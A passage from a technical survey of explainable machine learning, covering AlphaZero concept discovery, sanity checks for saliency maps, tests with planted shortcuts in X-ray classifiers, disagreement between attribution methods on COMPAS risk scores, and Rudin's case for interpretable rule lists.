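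v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every move t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition but represents nothing. The researchers reversed the inequality to find what AlphaZero avoided.

Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the full version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the weaker version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in the network's activations, first for human games and then for AlphaZero's own games. It kept only vectors that AlphaZero's games always reproduced better, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the original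 candidates passed both filters. Passing the second filter shows that a concept is less typical of recorded human games than of AlphaZero's, but a human player may still have thought of it.

In one position where most players would use a rook to press an attack on the enemy king, AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. In another, it provoked a small weakness in front of the enemy king, which later let it give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and gain a lasting advantage.

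Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
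| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the gains and losses they describe imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears.

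Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, with only about four puzzles per concept in each round, and the new puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, although the researchers think players this experienced already do that.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers described some of the concepts in words but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete, and that it wasn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The study offers some evidence that people can learn from a network's internal knowledge by example, even when nobody can state that knowledge clearly.

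### Finding concepts without naming them first

Nobody could list every concept in a language model in advance. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, the subject of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. In a common version, training minimises

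‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Here z is the original set of activations, ẑ is the rebuilt set, and aᵢ is the activity of unit i. Each unit is a candidate concept. Researchers name it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a guess that needs testing.

Chess makes such guesses easier to check because people can write exact rules for many chess ideas, which they can't do for most ideas in a language model. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), researchers used related methods to find features in a chess network and interpreted them from the squares that activated them most. They then wrote rules for what the features seemed to detect and measured how often the rules matched the activations. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were.

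## Bone-age X-rays with planted shortcuts: testing explanations against a known answer

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows how the model reached its answer. Researchers can get around this by tampering with the model in a known way. If they scramble what a network has learned, its explanations should change. If they train a network to rely on a mark they added to the images, its explanations should point to that mark.

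### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for heat maps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compares the maps for the same image before and after. The second compares the trained network's maps with those of a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which can memorise its training examples but can only guess on new ones. If a method's maps stay much the same in either check, they can't help anyone find a fault in what the network has learned.

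| Method | When the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps stayed the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the maps still looked similar |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network's units. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. People liked these maps because they were sharp, but the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

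Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because, with a black baseline, its scores depend on pixel brightness as well as on the model. Suppose a linear model takes two black pixels (0) and two white ones (1) as input, and its weights are 3, −2, 2 and −1. The method multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness, giving scores of 0, 0, 2 and −1. If random weights of −1, 4, −1 and 2 replace the originals, the scores become 0, 0, −1 and 2. Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but a map that shows only their size highlights the white pixels either way. In a map of a full image, a viewer would recognise the object and could easily conclude that the network had used it.

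### The dispute over sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images. Images in a standard handwritten-digit dataset contain only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one might both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps for an untrained network looked different. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients, and that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

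Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that tests that randomize a network's weights contradict tests that alter its input. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both under random weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the layers, also beat them. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two explanations for the conflict don't depend on it.

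One is that noise does well in the sanity check. Researchers often compare maps A and B with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero. A method that produced only noise would therefore seem highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradient maps are naturally noisy, which improves their score.

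The other is that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the grass affect the output. Strong activations from the lower layers also still tend to dominate the output. If one group of units has activations ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized.

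Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to a change in the model, but they recommend using the check only to detect whether explanations respond at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their blurring test doesn't fully vindicate guided backpropagation, because in a photograph with one central object, a map that merely outlines the object may cover most of what the network uses. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original finding, since every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

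### Planting a hospital tag

A method can pass these checks and still miss a fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could expose a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect. In the main task, models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, with 12,282 images for training. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

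The researchers planted one of three shortcuts in the images of a single class: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that had no tag and that the network did not classify as "pre-puberty", then added the tag:

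spurious score = share of these images that the network now classifies as "pre-puberty"

If the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such images, the score would be 0.90. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class.

They then compared heat maps in three ways, again using SSIM:

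- **Known signal:** the faulty network's map for a tagged image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the faulty network's map for an untagged image, compared with the sound network's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because someone who looks only at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the sound network's map for a tagged image, compared with the faulty network's map. A high value is bad, because the sound network would look faulty.

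By the researchers' rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure and shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
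| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it. None highlighted the blurred background well, though this result is less certain because an appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but it gave similar maps for faulty and sound networks, as we would expect from the sanity checks.

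The methods also highlighted the tag when a network ignored it. The similarity between a sound network's map for a tagged X-ray and the ideal map for a faulty one was 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore discard a sound network.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps for ordinary X-rays gave no sign of the fault, but three of the methods scored below 0.4, which by the researchers' own rule means that the faulty and sound networks produced rather different maps. Noisy maps will differ anyway, so without a comparison between pairs of sound networks, we can't tell whether the tag caused the difference. A developer normally has only one network, and would have to recognise its map as abnormal without a sound network's map for comparison.

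### Concepts and training examples

The researchers ran similar tests on TCAV, which measures how much a concept affects a class, and on influence functions, which rank training examples. For TCAV, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV detected a faulty network's reliance on the tag or the stripes if the user supplied those as concepts, but it had trouble with the blur even when the user supplied it. If the user tested only the parts of the hand, the scores for faulty and sound networks didn't differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

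A method called ACE finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so users don't have to name the shortcut first. However, it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

When the network was faulty, influence functions returned more tagged training images for a tagged X-ray, so a user who chose a tagged image might spot the pattern. But more of the top-ranked images also came from the correct class. Researchers had used the share of correct-class images as a sign of a good explanation, and by that measure the faulty network looked better.

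Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using these methods to confirm a suspicion about a visible mark. The user has to apply them to images that contain the mark and, for heat maps and TCAV, request an explanation for the class that the mark predicts. This fits the COVID-19 audit, in which heat maps highlighted side markers that were plainly visible in the X-rays.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

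Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so the researchers also recruited 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

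| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people who hadn't been warned to reject the faulty model, and among those who had, only the TCAV group rejected it. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

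The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, while the control group rated both 4. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough to stop anyone from using the model. Influential images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the models apart. The participants were also looking at images of dogs, and radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more.

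### Information that people couldn't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier and trained it to tell explanations of faulty models from explanations of sound ones:

1. Plant a shortcut in simple pictures of shapes. It was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image.
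2. Train 100 faulty and 100 sound models from different random starting points.
3. Explain images with 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier on the labelled explanations.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new images. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score.

A score of 50% means that the classifier found no useful information. The idea comes from information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would equal 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers weren't accurate enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead. These are the ranges across the three shortcuts:

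| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (coloured solids) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given heat maps, even for images that had no shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see nothing suspicious in these maps.

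Cardozo and colleagues also showed why the earlier measures are hard to interpret. In their test, an artificial heat map of pure noise had a known-signal score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect map, but their classifier's accuracy was 51% with the noise and 82% with the perfect map. The noise map's high score seems to contradict the finding that noise has a similarity near zero. The constant C in the SSIM formula probably explains the discrepancy. If a map's values are small compared with C, the ratio is close to 1 whatever the map shows, so the result of an SSIM comparison can depend on how the maps are scaled.

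The reply doesn't give developers a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled faulty or sound, and the faulty ones in each test all had the same shortcut. A developer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and anyone who could build it would already know what to look for. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut. The experiment does show that a lack of information in the explanations wasn't necessarily why the 200 participants failed.

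### Making sure of the answer

A network trained with a planted shortcut may also use other evidence, so planting the shortcut doesn't guarantee a known answer. The spurious score shows that adding the tag can change a prediction, but the network might rely on both the tag and the bones when it processes a tagged X-ray of a young child's hand. The ideal map in the bone-age study assigns no importance to the bones, so it could penalise a correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test, which had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could classify them from either the animal or the background alone.

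Their solution was to make the original content useless. They chose pairs of similar bird species, assigned each photograph a random label, and then altered only the photographs labelled "positive", by adding a watermark, for example. A network that ignored the alteration could expect to be right only half the time, so one with over 95% accuracy must have been relying almost entirely on the alteration. They then measured how much of a heat map fell in the altered region F:

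attribution share = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

For such a network, the share should be close to 100%. The region has to include the place where a watermark would have been, because a network can use the watermark's absence to classify an image as "negative".

The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. In these networks, no heat-map method consistently put close to 100% of the credit on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when that region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would average 40%, so SHAP was well above chance but still put almost a third of the credit on pixels that could hardly have mattered. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map could mislead people about why the network gave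 a negative answer.

A test with text had a starker result. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the network's attention scores, so someone reading those scores as an explanation would have learned almost nothing about what the network relied on.

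The researchers recommend a "dry run" before using an explanation method on a real model. The developer first trains a similar model that must rely on a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it. This can rule out a method that misses the planted feature, but a method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler shortcut in the real data. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings to guarantee that the right answer is known, but acknowledges that these may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

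### Measuring faithfulness without a known answer

For an ordinary model, researchers rely on indirect measures such as comprehensiveness, which involves removing the highest-scoring features. This can leave an input unlike the training data. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by using blurred patches, which keep an image's colours, but they acknowledge that the result depends on how the tester alters the image.

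Another approach removes the top-scoring features from the data and retrains the model. If accuracy falls, those features presumably mattered. Retraining ensures that the altered inputs resemble the training data, but it also produces a different model. Suppose the original model relied only on feature x₁, and x₂ carries the same information. A model retrained without x₁ could use x₂ and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly indicate that x₁ was unimportant to the original model.

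These measures still don't produce a stable ranking of methods. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have given conflicting results about which method is most faithful. They trace many of these conflicts to unstated choices, such as the baseline or the kind of perturbation, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would let readers see when two studies had measured different things, though not which choice was right.

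### Matching a radiologist's outline

Another popular test compares heat maps with the judgement of experts. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues asked radiologists to outline signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays, then compared the outlines with maps from seven heat-map methods and three types of network. The research suggests that heat maps underperform compared with human clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School.

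The researchers used two measures. Intersection over union divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. If a radiologist's outline and a heat map's highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the result is 50/150, or about 0.33. The hit rate is less strict. It is the share of heat maps whose highest-scoring point falls inside the outline.

Both measure plausibility, because the radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, a faithful map would highlight the tag and score zero, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs could score well. A low score may mean that the map is wrong, that the network is using the wrong evidence, or that it needs only part of the diseased area. The comparison is still useful to a doctor who wants the map to locate disease, but the results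 were discouraging for that purpose.

Newer medical studies often check only whether explanations look plausible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified images, and reviewers saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them.

### Training a model to give better-looking explanations

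If plausible explanations showed that a model was using the right evidence, then training it to produce them should make it more reliable. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this idea, which researchers call explanation-guided learning. In its usual form, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is large when the heat map does not match a region a person marked as relevant, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

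The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They tested the trained networks on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They also tested them on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, to measure directly which one the networks relied on.

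Training on the explanations mainly improved how they looked. The share of the heat map that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut's help rose by at most 1.6 points. A simpler method, which also trained the network on images with everything but the clothing removed, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. It worked best for the square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, and less well for the colour cast, which also covered the clothing.

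Faithfulness did not track either result. The researchers measured it by disturbing features in order of their scores and checking whether the highest-scoring ones changed the output earliest and most. In the test with the strongest link between background and label, removing the background during training made one network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but its explanations became less faithful under all six methods tested, including LIME and SHAP. A network that relied on the coloured square could still have highly faithful explanations, because they correctly highlighted the square.

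Dembinsky and colleagues used small synthetic images, and real shortcuts may behave differently. Still, their results give developers a reason not to train for agreement with human outlines and then cite that agreement as evidence that a shortcut is gone.

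## A criminal-risk score: when explanations disagree, and the case for readable models

An ordinary model has no planted shortcut to check explanations against, so data scientists often run several explanation methods and see whether the results agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often they agree. One of its examples came from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS is also a central example in Rudin's argument against using black boxes for such decisions at all.

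### Six methods and 4,937 defendants

The researchers had a public dataset of 4,937 defendants, but not COMPAS itself. Each defendant was labelled high or low risk according to their COMPAS score and described by seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior offences, time spent in jail, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person reoffended within two years. A court can't know the last of these when it uses the score. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the label, and it matched the label in 84% of the test cases. The explanations therefore describe this network rather than COMPAS.

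They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

To decide what counts as disagreement, they first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All 25 used such methods in their daily work, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is among developers in general.

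All but one of the 25 said that the sizes of the scores can't be compared between methods. LIME's scores, for example, are coefficients of a surrogate model, while SHAP's are shares of a prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring sign when choosing the k:

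- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k that appears in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts only shared features with the same sign.
- **Rank agreement** counts only shared features in the same position.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

Suppose two methods explain why the network rated a defendant high risk, and k is 3. A plus sign means the feature pushed the prediction towards "high".

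| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 2 | Prior offences (+) | Time in jail (+) |
| 3 | Time in jail (+) | Prior offences (+) |

Feature agreement is 3/3, because both lists contain the same features. Sign agreement is 2/3, because the methods give age opposite signs. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only age has the same position in both lists. Signed rank agreement is 0, because age's signs differ.

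The other two measures compare how the methods order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and here it is 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. It is 2/3 here, because only prior offences and time in jail swap places.

### What the comparison found

On the COMPAS data, the researchers compared each method's top five features (k = 5). Feature agreement was fairly high, but this means little because any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three. The measure therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Scores on the stricter measures were lower. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple individual defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite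 orders for those defendants.

The gradient methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. This happened with every measure and with both types of model that have gradients.

Disagreement was worse on news text. The model sorted sentences into four topics, and the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is more than the 0.02 or so expected by chance, but a user comparing two lists would usually find nine in ten words out of place or missing.

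On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. However, the two methods are closely related, and each picture probably had only a few regions to rank because the regions came from outlines of objects. Gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

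### How people chose between conflicting explanations

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, data scientists and engineers. The paper's full account lists 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, though its introduction gives the total as 24. Each participant saw five pairs, and in 68% of the answers they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to an appendix, the researchers had chosen for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best, so typical cases would probably show more disagreement.

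Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, for example because its theory is sounder or its paper is newer | 33% |
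| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the methods for tables | 23% |

None of these reasons concerns whether the explanation describes the network accurately. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the aim is to find a fault. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who expected prior offences to matter might have rejected the same explanation.

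The most quoted result is that 86% of respondents either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using the method with the best-documented software, and five had no answer. The other two said they would measure faithfulness.

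### Why correct explanations can disagree

Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out sampling noise as the cause. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so KernelSHAP could use them all and return exact Shapley values, and the researchers ran the other sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference. Most of the disagreement must have arisen because the methods measure different things.

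The two groups of gradient methods show this. For the formula in the first section, y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3 with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as plain gradients, 10 and 5. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give 10 and 20, the same as occlusion. The methods within each group agree, but the two groups rank the features in opposite orders.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all do a version of what LIME does. Each one fits a linear model g to the black box f on altered copies of the input. The methods differ only in which copies they use and what the linear model has to match:

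| Method | Altered copies | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely close to the input | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled down towards zero | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Output |
| LIME | Some features removed, favouring nearly complete copies | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Some features removed, favouring nearly complete and nearly empty copies | Output |

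Suppose a risk score is p² + 1.5a, and a defendant has p = 1 and a = 1. The gradients are 2 for p and 1.5 for a, so p ranks first. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 1 for p and 1.5 for a, so a ranks first. The gradient is more accurate for small changes. If p rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.21, close to the 0.2 that the gradient predicts and about twice the 0.1 implied by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients are more accurate for removing p altogether, which lowers the score by 1, while the gradient predicts a fall of 2.

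Han and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least

d(f, G) = min over g, max over x of the error between f and g

This is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. It is zero only if the black box is linear. Asking for the best explanation therefore makes no sense until the user chooses a neighbourhood.

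*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to correlation between features, which makes marginal and conditional SHAP scores differ, and to interaction between features. Suppose part of a model's output is 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally often 1 and −1. For an input where both are 1, a method that measures the effect of x₁ alone gives x₁ a score of 0, because its effect averages to zero over the possible values of x₂. A method that removes x₁ from the full input gives it a score of 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two features, so x₁ gets 1.5.

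A single method can also give conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how changing the size of the patch hidden during occlusion can change which areas the heat map highlights. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share the same baseline, value function and other settings. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. Different results mean that something is unstable if the methods were supposed to compute the same quantity; otherwise, the user has asked two different questions.

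### Attempts to remove the disagreement

Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where the methods agree. In their example, the interaction is 3x₁ when x₂ is 1, and every method gives x₁ the same score for those inputs. GRANITE searches for such regions with a small decision tree. In hourly bicycle-hire records, one useful split separated working days, which have rush-hour peaks, from other days, when demand peaks in the afternoon. Across three types of model and four comparisons of methods, a single split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement, and a tree three levels deep left 2% to 16%.

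This remedy shows the user where the model's behaviour changes, without altering the model. But a model whose behaviour changes smoothly may need many regions, which leaves the user with many explanations to follow.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement between two explanations

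The training used plain gradients and integrated gradients as the two explanations. With λ = 0.5, the pairwise rank agreement between them rose from 87% to 96% on a housing dataset. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not used, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, improving agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets tested the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

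A network might make its explanations agree by making them all equally meaningless. To test for this, the researchers added columns of random numbers to the data. LIME put at least one of these among the top five features in 11.8% of cases for ordinary networks and 9.1% for the retrained ones, so the explanations hadn't become worse in this respect. This is a weak test, since it only catches explanations that favour useless features.

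Training for agreement doesn't help anyone who needs to understand an existing model, because it produces a different one. It also removes a warning sign. When two methods disagree because a feature interacts with others, the user can learn from the disagreement that one number can't describe that feature. Two methods can also agree while both miss a shortcut, as the heat maps of the bone-age networks missed the blurred background. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement alone doesn't make a model easier to understand, and they didn't test whether people judged the retrained models any better.

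Two of Krishna and colleagues' participants suggested using a measure of faithfulness to choose between conflicting explanations, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that these measures conflict too. For a precise question, such as whether a longer record would raise this defendant's score, the best remedy is still to change the feature and run the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

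All these remedies assume that whoever supplies the explanation is honest, although a model's owner can also make its explanations hide its bias.

### Explanations may only work for simple models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They compare all models of a given type that would make the same prediction for an input with the subset that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset allows fewer combinations of predictions on other inputs than the full set does.

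They proved that common explanations fail this test for types of model with no limit on complexity. SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. These explanations become informative once complexity is limited, for example by capping the tree's depth.

A gradient puts limits on the output at nearby inputs only if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the slope at an input is 2. With no such limit, increasing the input by half a unit could change the output by almost any amount. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit, the output must rise by between 0.875 and 1.125.

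The researchers conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, and have proved one version of this for tabular data. A trained network may behave much more simply than its type allows, but a user can't be sure of that without separate evidence. The researchers therefore suggest supplying information about the model's stability along with the explanation. They consider the problem less serious for debugging than for legal or safety-critical uses.

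### Three rules that matched COMPAS

If only simple models can be explained reliably, it may be better to use a simple model from the start, as Rudin argued in 2018. She wrote that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that a tenth of the explanations are wrong can't trust any particular one.

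This argument is strongest against surrogates meant to approximate the whole model. A counterfactual can be correct without reproducing the rest of the model, because it shows only how a particular input would have to change to get a different prediction.

A surrogate can mislead because it can reproduce a model's outputs using quite different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same caution applies to the network that Krishna and colleagues trained, because it had race as an input and COMPAS may not.

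Rudin's alternative is a list of rules that a computer learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| If the person is male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise | No arrest |

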